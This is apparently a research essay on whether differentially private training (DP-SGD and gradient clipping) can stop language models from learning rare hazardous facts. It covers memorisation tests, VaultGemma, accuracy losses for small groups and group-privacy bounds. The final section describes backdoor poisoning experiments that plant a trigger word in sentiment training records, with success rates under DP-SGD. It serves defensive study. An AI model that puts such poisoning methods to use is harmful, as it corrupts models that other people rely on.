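The experiment is a poor guide to large models, though. The training set had 580 sentences per epoch, in batches of about 64. Serious private training uses batches of hundreds of thousands so that the signal shared across examples can outgrow the noise. A fact repeated 60 times per epoch made up about a tenth of the data. If a model missed such a fact, the noise probably stopped it from learning anything, and the experiment included no other task that could have ruled this out.

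### Secrets lost, tasks kept

The main comparison by Noor and colleagues, which used planted email addresses and phone numbers, left open whether the noise had simply prevented learning. They checked this in a less-noticed second audit, choosing training settings separately for each model to get good task performance.

In that audit, ordinary fine-tuning led Gemma-2-2B to reveal 94 percent of the secrets that appeared ten times in its training data. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, it revealed none, even of those repeated 50 times. It still sorted news stories by topic with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 93 percent after ordinary training, and judged whether one sentence follows from another with 79 percent accuracy, compared with 87 percent. It also learned to extract personal details from a given text, and did so perfectly 86 percent of the time.

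This is the strongest evidence for selective suppression, because the model learned how to handle phone numbers in general without learning the particular ones. Another model, Llama-3.2-1B, didn't reveal the particular numbers either, but its accuracy on the sentence task fell from 80 to 47 percent, where guessing among the three answers would give 33 percent.

### New articles for an older model

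Ramesh and colleagues tested real facts, which are less tidy than phone numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training data stops in 2020, on Wikipedia articles written later, 124 about AI and 231 about science, mixed with 20,000 others. They then gave the model each title and had it write the article. A second language model split the result into single claims and checked them against the real article. The scores are the percentage of claims that the article supported.

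| GPT-J model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned on other Wikipedia articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuned normally on the new articles | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with DP-SGD, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Private training lost most of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning made over the original model. At ε = 16, GPT-J gained 0.9 points on AI articles, compared with 4.8 from ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.5 points on science, compared with 4.0. Measured against the model fine-tuned only on other articles, though, the ε = 16 model gained nearly half as much on AI as the ordinary one did. The ordinary gains are also small for a model that went through the articles 15 times, so there wasn't much new knowledge for the noise to block.

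Graduate students who checked claims from 30 AI articles by each model saw a larger difference. Among the articles with better automatic scores, they found support for 54 percent of the normal model's claims and 32 percent of the ε = 16 model's. The students often disagreed with the automatic checker about whether the source supported a claim, so the scores in the table are rough.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested GPT-J on 250 Wikipedia articles from its original training data. It scored 29.7 before fine-tuning, 30.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 29.5 and 30.6 after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and ε = 8. Private fine-tuning left the older knowledge intact. A defence against hazardous knowledge therefore has to apply the cap during pretraining. Adding it only during fine-tuning would take less compute, but anything dangerous that the model learned in pretraining would still be there.

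### A model trained privately from the start

Sinha and colleagues trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, on the 13 trillion tokens that Google had assembled for Gemma 2. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch and a noise multiplier σ of 0.61. The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence.

With these settings, one sequence could have little effect. Training drew each of the roughly 12.7 billion sequences about four times. Even if a sequence's clipped gradient pointed the same way every time, its contributions would add up to only about four times the clipping threshold $C$, while the noise in any one direction accumulated to about $0.61\,C\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or $194C$. The signal from a detail that occurred in only one sequence was therefore weak even compared with what the guarantee allows.

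Sinha and colleagues tested for memorization by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each of roughly a million samples of training text and comparing its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, while every ordinary Gemma model produced some. However, the test detects only copied wording, and a broad sample of training text is weak evidence about passages that occur hundreds of times.

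Private pretraining also did not prevent the model from memorizing text later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma normally, with settings chosen for task performance, it reproduced 96 percent of the secrets shown to it ten times. Anyone with the model's parameters and the missing documents could presumably teach it the missing knowledge the same way.

### Facts, or ability in general?

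VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz without answer options, while the ordinary Gemma 3 1B answered 39.8 percent. VaultGemma also did worse on every other test, so the TriviaQA gap alone is not enough to show the predicted loss of facts. Most of the other tests are multiple choice, where guessing raises a weak model's score, so a fair comparison has to subtract the score expected from chance. The last column below gives VaultGemma's score above chance as a share of Gemma 3's.

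| Test | Chance | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33.3 | 46.2 | 49.3 | 80% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 66% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 64% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 58% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 39% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 28% |
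| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 11% |

VaultGemma lost more on trivia than on most of the other tests, but it also lost more on HellaSwag, which requires hardly any specific facts. It scored barely above chance on the harder science questions. Its BoolQ result is also weaker than it looks in the table, because a model that always answered yes would score about 62 percent. The model seems to have lost ability in general, and somewhat more than average on facts.

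A comparison with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 also suggests that private training doesn't mainly remove facts. If it did, VaultGemma should have done better than GPT-2 on tests of general ability such as HellaSwag, and worse on trivia. Instead, GPT-2 scored higher on HellaSwag (47.9 to 39.1) and answered fewer trivia questions correctly (6.0 percent). This is only a rough check, because GPT-2 was trained on much less text.

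TriviaQA is also a poor measure of rare knowledge, since many of its answers appear widely on the web. Scores broken down by how often each answer appears in the training data would be much more useful than the total score. The total mostly shows that VaultGemma lost a good deal of common knowledge, which the defence was supposed to leave intact. Google warns on the model card that VaultGemma is not a knowledge base.

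The difference was smaller when the models could choose what to write about a topic. Ramesh and colleagues also ran their article test on these models. VaultGemma scored 43.2 on AI, 39.5 on science and 22.0 on a random set of older articles, roughly four-fifths of Gemma 3's score on each. A model can keep its score up in this test by making general statements, while a quiz requires a specific name or date. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which came out before those articles were written. Gemma 3 isn't an exact control, because its training data differed from VaultGemma's, but the larger Gemma 2 model that shared VaultGemma's data mixture did about as well as Gemma 3.

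### More data, more compute

VaultGemma is small, and Sinha and McKenna say it is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. They expect further research to narrow the gap. If models trained this way regained general ability but still didn't learn rare facts, the defence would look much better than it does now.

The best guide to this is *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which gives formulas for predicting a private model's loss from its size, its data and the noise. The researchers fitted the formulas to training runs of models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They found that, for a training run of $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while ordinary scaling laws give about 10 billion. To train a billion-parameter model well, they suggest data from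 a billion people, a generous ε of about 10 and about $10^{23}$ operations.

Beyond some point, extra compute hardly helps unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. The formula for ε given earlier explains why. It makes ε roughly proportional to $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, and the chance $q$ of drawing an example equals the batch size $B$ divided by the number of examples $N$. To hold ε fixed, the noise has to grow with the batch:

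$$\sigma \propto \frac{B\sqrt{T}}{N\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\sigma}{B} \propto \frac{\sqrt{T}}{N\varepsilon}$$

For very large batches, the noise left after averaging over the batch, $\sigma/B$, does not depend on batch size. With smaller batches, increasing the batch size still reduces the noise. According to McKenna and colleagues, the gains start to fade at a batch size of around $N\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$. For VaultGemma's settings, that is about 57 million sequences, a hundred times more than it used. By this rule of thumb, VaultGemma was limited by compute rather than data, and a run with much more compute could have closed a good part of the gap.

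Relaxing the privacy guarantee is a less promising shortcut. McKenna and colleagues found that at ε = 1,000, which is too high to give a meaningful formal guarantee, the best balance of model size and training data was still closer to the balance at ε = 1 than to that of ordinary training.

The scaling laws predict average loss, so they don't directly predict how well a model learns rare facts. At a small ε, a model couldn't learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, however much the developer spent on training, because the guarantee doesn't depend on scale. More data would help the model learn facts that have several copies, since ten times more data from the same kinds of source would contain about ten times as many copies of each fact. More compute on the same data would also help, because bigger batches draw each sequence more often. In VaultGemma, a sequence's influence was far below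 the accumulated noise, so it could increase without any change in ε.

Rare facts with a few copies would therefore probably return along with general ability. According to Feldman's theory, part of the gap comes from missing those facts, so no developer could close it completely while keeping them all out.

### Clipping without the noise

Noise accounts for much of this cost, so it would be convenient if clipping worked alone. The early evidence was surprisingly good. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues hid a random nine-digit number in a small text collection and trained a tiny language model on it. They measured memorization by what they called exposure:

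$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true secret})$$

The rank comes from sorting all possible secrets by the probability the model assigns them. An exposure of 1 puts the true secret in the middle of the list, and each additional point halves its distance from the top. Ordinary training gave an exposure of 31, which put the secret first among a billion. Clipping with so little noise that ε was a billion reduced exposure to 2.8, while the model's test loss rose only from 1.17 to 1.26. Adding enough noise to bring ε down to 0.65 lowered exposure further, to 1.1, but raised the loss to 1.69, so clipping accounted for most of the drop in exposure and little of the rise in loss.

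Speech recognition gave a similar result without adding noise during training. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, fine-tuned models with 300 and 600 million parameters to transcribe speech. They added recordings of seven random words at four times normal speed, which a model could transcribe only if it had memorized them. After ordinary training, the larger model had almost perfectly memorized the recordings that appeared 16 times. Per-example clipping reduced exposure to about 1 for every recording, whether it had appeared once or 16 times. The rate of wrongly transcribed words rose from 4.00 to 4.09 percent in the larger model and from 4.44 to 4.95 percent in the smaller one. Clipping also made training the larger model take about twice as long.

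Wang and colleagues avoided the slowdown by clipping the average gradient of the four examples on each processor core. This protected nearly as well and kept transcription about as accurate as before. According to a follow-up, *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024), the protection weakens as more examples share a core, and if the whole batch shares one core, clipping only rescales the learning rate.

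Newer tests on language models are less favourable. Noor and colleagues found that clipping helped a lot with moderately rare secrets. When secrets appeared ten times, clipping cut the share revealed from 64 to 2 percent for Llama-3.2-1B and from 88 to 41 percent for Gemma-2-2B, with almost no loss in task performance. At 50 repeats, both models revealed every secret with or without clipping. Gemma-3-1B revealed more with clipping (83 percent) than without it (62 percent). In the GPT-2 experiment, the setting without noise apparently still clipped every gradient, and the model learned facts that appeared only 15 times in training.

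The results may disagree because the planted material differed in how unusual it was. Speech at four times normal speed is unlike anything else in its training set, so it probably produces very large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. The GPT-2 sentences were all short made-up facts, so there was no ordinary text whose influence clipping could increase relative to theirs. A dangerous detail in a well-written chemistry paper might not stand out from the rest of the training data either, in which case clipping would barely reduce its influence.

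### Absent, or only less likely?

A suppressed fact may be missing from the model, or it may still be there with a lower probability. The GPT-2 experiment can't distinguish the two, because it counts any fact with an average probability below one half as not learned. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.3. Someone who asks ten times has a 97 percent chance of getting it at least once, which is enough if they can check the answers.

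The evidence suggests that these models really do fail to learn arbitrary strings. Noor and colleagues sampled ten completions for each secret from each model trained with DP-SGD at ε = 5. None of about 96,000 attempts succeeded, so the average chance per attempt was probably below one in 30,000. The models also assigned the planted secrets barely higher probability than similar ones they had never seen. Models trained with clipping and almost no noise retained more, with an exposure of 2.8, which places a secret in the top seventh of the candidates. That is useless to someone guessing among a billion numbers, but if a technical quantity had only seven plausible values, a ranking that good would put the right one first.

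The evidence is less clear for ordinary facts. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning made GPT-J's predictions flatter, spreading probability over more possible next words. Flattening alone does little to hide a fact, because if the right word is still the most probable one, a user can get it by having the model always choose its top prediction. On text from GPT-J's original training data, the private and ordinary models largely agreed on the likely words, with an average overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and factual accuracy held up. On the new articles, the overlap fell to 0.62 and the models made more false claims. The difference in overlap is modest, and overlap doesn't measure whether the right word came first.

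The private models usually made false claims about what they had not learned, rather than leaving it out. Asked to write about AlphaEvolve, an AI system for designing algorithms, GPT-J after ordinary fine-tuning wrongly described it as a tool for generating molecular structures. The two private versions described it as a shooter video game in separate attempts, and invented details about weapons and studios. Across the AI articles, the ratio of true to false claims that recurred between attempts fell from 0.49 with ordinary training to 0.34 at ε = 8. The errors were hard to spot from the writing itself, because the private models' text often scored as more fluent than the ordinary model's.

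Ramesh and colleagues link this to a theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data must make false statements at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once. A model can get below this rate by being overconfident about facts it has seen. Noise has the opposite effect. In a toy model of who eats what and where, Ramesh and colleagues found that adding more noise made more of the model's statements false.

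Wrong answers might hinder someone who wants to build a weapon, particularly if they can't test them. They could also harm a doctor or safety engineer who asks about something equally rare. Such errors are also hard to measure with a multiple-choice exam such as WMDP, which records only the option the model ranks highest. A model with flattened predictions could still rank the right option highest and score well, even if it usually went wrong when it had to write the answer out.

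## What else is lost when influence is limited?

A cap on influence lowers accuracy most on groups of examples that are small or hard to learn, whether or not they are dangerous. The evidence comes mainly from fairness research, where the small groups are often groups of people, such as speakers of a minority dialect. Researchers call this uneven loss disparate impact. Feldman's theorem gives a reason to expect it, since under the theorem a model that can't memorize loses accuracy where data is scarce.

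### Small groups lose more

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first showed the effect by training models with and without DP-SGD on several tasks. They trained gender classifiers on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. They trained sentiment classifiers on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, using ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99 for the DP-SGD runs. In both tasks, DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for the smaller group.

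To speed up training, the researchers had made the tweet task artificially easy by adding an emoji to about nine in ten tweets. The emoji revealed both the dialect and the right answer. The private models learned the standard English tweets almost perfectly, but they apparently didn't fully learn the two emojis for African-American English, even though each appeared in roughly 450 training tweets.

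A third task was to classify 60,000 nature photographs into eight classes, which ranged in size from 1,119 fish to 20,574 birds. At ε = 4.67 the private model nearly matched the ordinary one on the large classes and did much worse on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, since both models recognized them well from relatively few photographs.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a small language model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with a cap on each user's influence and a privacy guarantee looser than ε = 10. This private model and an ordinarily trained one both predicted the next word with about 18 percent accuracy. But the private model used fewer different words and did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. It did better for users with tiny vocabularies because it tended to predict very common words. Overall accuracy hardly changed because common words account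 for most correct predictions, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the loss.

The clearest numbers come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. The ordinary model recognized 97 percent of new 8s and 99 percent of new 2s. The private model, at ε = 6.23, recognized 77 percent of the 8s and 98 percent of the 2s.

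### Size is only part of it

Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the digit experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* and found a much larger gap. Private training lowered accuracy by 0.07 on the 2s and by 0.68 on the 8s, so the model classified only a quarter of the 8s correctly.

Much of the difference between the two experiments probably comes from the learning rate, which Xu and colleagues set five times lower. Raising the clipping threshold from 1 to 5 has about the same effect as raising the learning rate fivefold. When they did this, the loss on the 8s fell from 0.68 to 0.11 with no change in ε. The size of the gap therefore depends as much on the training settings as on the privacy guarantee.

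They also tested models that predict income from census records, using the US Adult dataset and a Dutch one, each in its original form and with the numbers of men and women changed.

| Dataset | Men | Women | Points lost, men | Points lost, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 | 14,695 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Adult, equal numbers | 14,000 | 14,000 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 30,147 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
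| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 | 24.0 |

In the original Adult data, men lost more accuracy than women even though they were the majority. The model trained without privacy was also less accurate for men, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the original Dutch data, men again lost more, although the model trained without privacy was slightly less accurate for women. Removing two-thirds of the women from the Dutch data reversed the result, so group size did matter there.

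According to Xu and colleagues, the group that lost more accuracy had longer gradients in every case. This is partly circular, because long gradients contribute to the loss, but a model that fits a group badly will also produce long gradients for it.

### From long gradients to lost accuracy

The digit experiment shows how the loss builds up. A random batch of 256 images contained about 28 images of a 2 and only two or three of an 8. Without clipping or noise, the 8s initially had an average gradient of length 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Their long gradients made up for their small number. After ten passes over the data, the gradients of every digit were shorter than 1.

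With DP-SGD, clipping shortened each 8's gradient to length 1, so the two or three 8s in a batch could hardly move the model. The model kept getting 8s wrong, which made their gradients even longer. Their average length reached 170 and was still 110 at the end of training, so clipping was removing about 99 percent of it. The noise then obscured much of what remained. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that either clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s from 97 to 93 percent, and that the two together lowered it to 77 percent.

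Xu and colleagues described the two effects in a formula for a single training step, using a simpler kind of noise than DP-SGD does. If a batch contains $b_k$ members of group $k$, the expected error in that group's average gradient is at most

$$\frac{1}{b_k}\left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon} + \sum_{i=1}^{b_k} \max(0, \lVert g_i \rVert - C)\right)$$

The first term is the noise, which matters more for a group with few members in the batch. The second is the gradient length that clipping removes, which matters more for a group with long gradients. A higher threshold $C$ reduces the second term but increases the first. A group can therefore lose accuracy because it is small, difficult, or both.

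*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same process in a small two-layer neural network. In the paper's model, each example contains a signal shared by its whole class and a more irregular pattern that the network must memorize to classify atypical examples. Clipping slows this memorization and noise disrupts it, so test error is higher on the atypical examples than on the data as a whole.

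### Errors of direction and errors of size

Clipping can change the length of a batch's average gradient, its direction, or both. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that the change of direction causes most of the harm. A higher learning rate can correct a step that is too short, but not one in the wrong direction, which moves the model away from a good fit to some group's examples. These errors add up because clipping repeatedly shortens the same group's gradients.

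In the toy batch used earlier to explain DP-SGD, clipping changed the average gradient from (0.525, 2.5) to (0.525, 0.25). This turned the average from within 12 degrees of the rare example's gradient to about 65 degrees away from it.

Esipova and colleagues tested the two errors separately on the digits, with few 8s and no noise. When they kept only the size error, the model recognized 93.5 percent of the 8s and 99.0 percent of the 2s. When they kept only the direction error, it recognized 84.1 percent of the 8s and 96.8 percent of the 2s.

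They also proved a condition under which one group loses more than another from the change of direction. Let $g$ be the batch's average gradient before clipping and $\bar g$ the average after it. Let $g_a$ be the average gradient of group $a$ over the whole dataset, and measure how much alignment the group loses by

$$\Delta_a = \cos\angle(g_a, g) - \cos\angle(g_a, \bar g)$$

Then group $a$ loses more than group $b$ if

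$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\bar g\rVert\,\Delta_a\big] > \frac{\lVert g_b\rVert}{\lVert g_a\rVert}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\bar g\rVert\,\Delta_b\big] + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\bar g\rVert^2\big]}{\lVert g_a\rVert}$$

where the averages are over random batches. Both terms on the right are divided by the length of $g_a$, so a group with long gradients meets the condition more easily. But long gradients aren't enough, because if clipping leaves the direction unchanged, $\Delta_a$ is zero. If the toy batch is the whole dataset, with the rare example as group $a$ and the other three as group $b$, the left side is about 0.32 and the right side about 0.005. The rare example loses by a wide margin.

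The proof covers a single step with a small learning rate and assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks don't have. Even so, when Esipova and colleagues trained a neural network on the Adult data, the measured difference between the groups stayed close to the bound.

### Poorly learned and more exposed

Clipping shrinks the gradients of hard examples the most, but these examples still have the weakest privacy. A clipped gradient has length $C$, the maximum the method allows, while an easy example's gradient may be far shorter. So even after losing most of its influence, the hard example still affects the model more than the easy one.

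The ε reported for a model is calculated as if every example used its full allowance at every step. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) calculates a separate ε for each example from the actual lengths of its gradient during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, these values ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35 percent of the examples reached the maximum. On the easier MNIST digits, only about 3 percent did.

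Examples that the model fitted badly had higher ε values. In CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44.2 percent higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. In a model trained to classify faces by gender, the average ε was 35.1 percent higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. Attacks meant to detect whether an example was in the training data showed a similar disparity.

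A strange and rare technical passage would probably have as much influence on the model as the limit allows, which is bad for the defence. The reported ε would still hold for the passage, but it would get none of the extra protection that easy examples get. Exposure here means that an attacker can detect an example's influence on the model. This is a much weaker condition than being able to get a correct answer from the model, so a model can be bad at 8s and still carry clear traces of particular 8s.

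### Can developers repair the loss?

Xu and colleagues proposed giving each group its own clipping threshold. Their method makes a noisy estimate of the share of each group's gradients that exceed a base threshold, and raises the threshold for groups where that share is high. On the unbalanced digits, the loss was 0.04 for the 8s and 0.03 for the 2s, with the same ε as before. Overall accuracy also improved.

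They compared this with reweighting, which gives examples from small groups more weight. Reweighting equalized the loss on the digits at about 0.15, but only by greatly raising the loss on the 2s. It changed nothing on the original Adult data, because the larger group had the longer gradients there. Yu and colleagues warn that giving more weight to examples on which the model does poorly would also increase those examples' exposure.

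Both methods need to know which group each example belongs to. Esipova and colleagues avoided this requirement by multiplying all gradients by the same factor, which preserves the average's direction, and clipping only those that are still too long. In the toy batch, a factor of 0.1 would turn the average into (0.0525, 0.25), and the rare example would again outweigh the other three by nearly five to one. Its contribution would be no larger than under ordinary clipping, but the others would contribute less.

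On the digits, this raised accuracy on the rare 8s from 26.3 percent with ordinary DP-SGD to 65.5 percent, compared with 84.3 percent without differential privacy. They also tested it on celebrity photographs, where the task was to classify gender and the harder group was people wearing glasses. Accuracy on that group rose from 74.0 percent to 84.5 percent, compared with 89.7 percent without differential privacy.

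Part of the disparity may come from poor tuning of the private models. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested a claim by de Oliveira and others that choosing settings specifically for private training can prevent the disparity. On six datasets at ε = 5, DP-SGD with settings taken from ordinary training widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Tuning the settings for the private model narrowed the gap on three datasets but eliminated it on only one, and it raised overall accuracy on all six. They also retested Esipova and colleagues' method, which narrowed the gap on only two datasets with tuned settings.

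The best results come from large models that start with ordinary pretraining. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model on 14 million public images, then fine-tuned it on chest X-rays using DP-SGD at ε = 8. On one large X-ray collection it scored 89.2, against 90.0 without privacy, on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. On another, the performance gaps between patients of different ages, sexes and races were not systematically larger than those of models trained without privacy. They found the same in models trained from scratch on smaller datasets, so pretraining can't be the only reason.

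This is strong evidence that limiting influence need not widen gaps between large demographic groups, but weaker evidence about rare knowledge. Pneumonia looks much the same in patients of different ages, so a model can learn about one group from another, but it can't learn an obscure drug interaction that way. Berrada and colleagues caution that a group may need some minimum size, and note that the guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data, where a model would learn most hazardous knowledge.

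### Stereotypes in VaultGemma

Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, tested VaultGemma for social bias. In one test, the model chose between sentences that differed only in a pronoun, and one sentence matched a stereotype about who does which job. VaultGemma chose the stereotyped sentence 50.3 percent of the time, almost exactly neutral, while the ordinary Gemma 3 1B chose it 58.8 percent. When grammar alone determined which person the pronoun referred to, the two models scored about the same.

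The effect was less consistent when the models wrote text freely. When they made predictions from tables or answered multiple-choice questions, their accuracy was mostly close to chance, so those results provide little evidence about bias.

Tenorio and colleagues suggest that private training weakened VaultGemma's learned associations between words that often occur together. If so, the model lost some very common associations, which fits its poor results on common trivia. Weaker stereotypes are welcome, but they don't show that the model serves minorities well. The study did not measure accuracy on small languages or rare subjects, so the size of those losses in language models can still only be inferred.

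### What would go missing with the hazards

Limiting per-example influence weakens what a model learns from rare or difficult examples, whether or not they are dangerous. If language models behave like the image classifiers, a cap tight enough to remove rare hazards would also weaken a model's knowledge of rare diseases, small languages and unusual industrial accidents. Some of this knowledge protects people. For example, the treatment for an uncommon poison may be as rare in the training data as the poison itself, and a capped model could lose both.

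The cap might even suppress harmless text more than dangerous text. A page in a small language is hard for the model to predict throughout, so its gradient is probably large. Clipping would then shrink that gradient much more than the gradient of a fluent English chemistry paper that contains a hazardous detail.

Repairs that restore accuracy for rare groups may also restore rare hazards. None of these studies tested this, but it follows from how the repairs work. Scaling all gradients equally preserves the direction needed to learn rare examples, whether they are safe or dangerous, and better tuning doesn't distinguish between the two either. At a fixed ε, the formal limit on what a model can learn from a single sequence would stay the same. But the rare groups in these experiments had hundreds of members, and a repair that helps a model learn from 500 unusual 8s should also help it learn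 a hazard that appears in 500 sequences.

Clipping by group could be more selective, because a developer could raise the limit only for rare material known to be harmless, such as text in small languages. The developer would have to identify this safe material but would not need to find the dangerous passages. Identifying it would be fairly easy for a language and much harder for medicine, where the same paper may describe how a rare infection spreads and how to treat it.

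## How much protection is left when many documents agree?

Differential privacy protects a group of training sequences much less than it protects any one of them. Once a few sequences contain the same technical detail, the formal guarantee no longer limits how well the model can learn it. In experiments, the protection lasts well beyond a few sequences, but it disappears when enough of them share the detail.

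### The guarantee for a group

Suppose $k$ sequences contain the same detail. Let $p_j$ be the probability that training produces a model that can state the detail when $j$ of those sequences are in the data. Adding one more sequence gives a neighbouring dataset, so the definition of differential privacy says that

$$p_j \le e^{\varepsilon} p_{j-1} + \delta$$

If we start with none of the sequences and apply this $k$ times, we get

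$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon} p_0 + \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

This property is called group privacy. For $k$ sequences together, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$, and the allowance $\delta$ grows exponentially too.

Suppose that $\varepsilon = 2$, as in VaultGemma, and that a model would guess a certain detail once in a million tries without having read it.

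| Sequences with the detail | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 | no limit |

VaultGemma's $\delta$ is about one in ten billion, so the second term hardly matters here. With a $\delta$ of one in 100,000, that term would add 3.4 percentage points for five sequences, more than the first term adds.

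A detail that is harder to guess gets only slightly more protection. The first term no longer sets a limit once $k$ reaches $\ln(1/p_0)/\varepsilon$, so if the detail is a thousand times harder to guess, only three or four more sequences are needed to reach that point. With VaultGemma's $\delta$, thirteen sequences are enough to remove the limit even for a detail the model could never have guessed.

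The table gives a ceiling, not a prediction, so seven sequences may not teach a model anything. The ceiling covers every method with this guarantee and every possible dataset, and a model would reach it only if each extra sequence multiplied its chance of stating the detail by the full factor of 7.4.

The formula holds for every differentially private method, so it is loose for any particular one. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, calculated the exact guarantee for DP-SGD. In a typical image-training setup with 2,000 steps and $\delta$ fixed at one in a million, a group's $\varepsilon$ stayed close to $k$ times the value for one example, even when it reached about 50. With $\delta$ fixed, the general formula was much looser. At $\sigma = 1$, Google's software for these calculations returned an infinite $\varepsilon$ for groups of nine or more. Exact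 accounting avoids this extra looseness, but a group's $\varepsilon$ still grows at least in proportion to its size.

Even the exact guarantee describes an extreme case. Ganesh shows that it is tight when the $k$ examples always push the model in the same direction, every other example has a gradient of zero, and an observer sees the model after every step. Real documents that share a fact also contain a lot of other material, and their gradients only partly align.

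### A rough estimate for VaultGemma

VaultGemma's published settings allow a rough estimate of how many sequences it would take in practice. As calculated earlier, one sequence could contribute at most about $4C$ over the whole run, compared with accumulated noise of about $194C$ in any one direction. If $k$ sequences all pull in the same direction, their total matches the noise when

$$k \approx \frac{\sigma C\sqrt{T}}{qTC} = \frac{\sigma}{q\sqrt{T}} \approx 48$$

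With seven sequences, where the guarantee in the table runs out, the combined pull is only about 15 percent of the noise. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Every clipped gradient has the full length $C$ at every draw, and training draws every sequence equally often.
- The whole gradient points toward the detail, in every sequence and throughout training. A sequence has 1,024 tokens, of which the detail may fill twenty. If only a tenth of the gradient's length pointed toward the detail, it would take about 480 sequences.
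- No other text pulls along the same direction. Related text would lower the number, and text that contradicts the detail would raise it.
- All steps count equally, with a constant learning rate and plain updates. If later training erased everything except the last tenth of the steps, the number would rise to about 150.
- The model knows the detail once the pull equals the noise. This threshold is arbitrary, and a model might need a pull several times stronger.

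Most of these assumptions make the number too low, and relaxing two of them together could raise it above a thousand. The estimate is therefore rough, somewhere from dozens to a few thousand sequences. It also counts sequences, not documents. Sinha and colleagues could sample a document up to seven times, so seven short documents could in principle supply 49 sequences.

Larger batches with the same noise would lower the number, because training would draw each sequence more often.

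### Backdoors under DP-SGD

Studies of data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data, test the same principle. One kind of attack creates a backdoor, which makes the model produce an output the attacker wants when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual word. Researchers add the examples themselves, so they know exactly how many it takes to create the backdoor.

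Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B to judge whether film-review sentences are positive or negative. They did this in *AMULET*, a software library for testing how defences affect risks they were not designed for. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random position in some of the 67,349 training records and gave those records the attacker's label. The attack succeeds when the finished model gives a new sentence that label because it contains "cf". They repeated each setting five times.

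| Poisoned records | Success without defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

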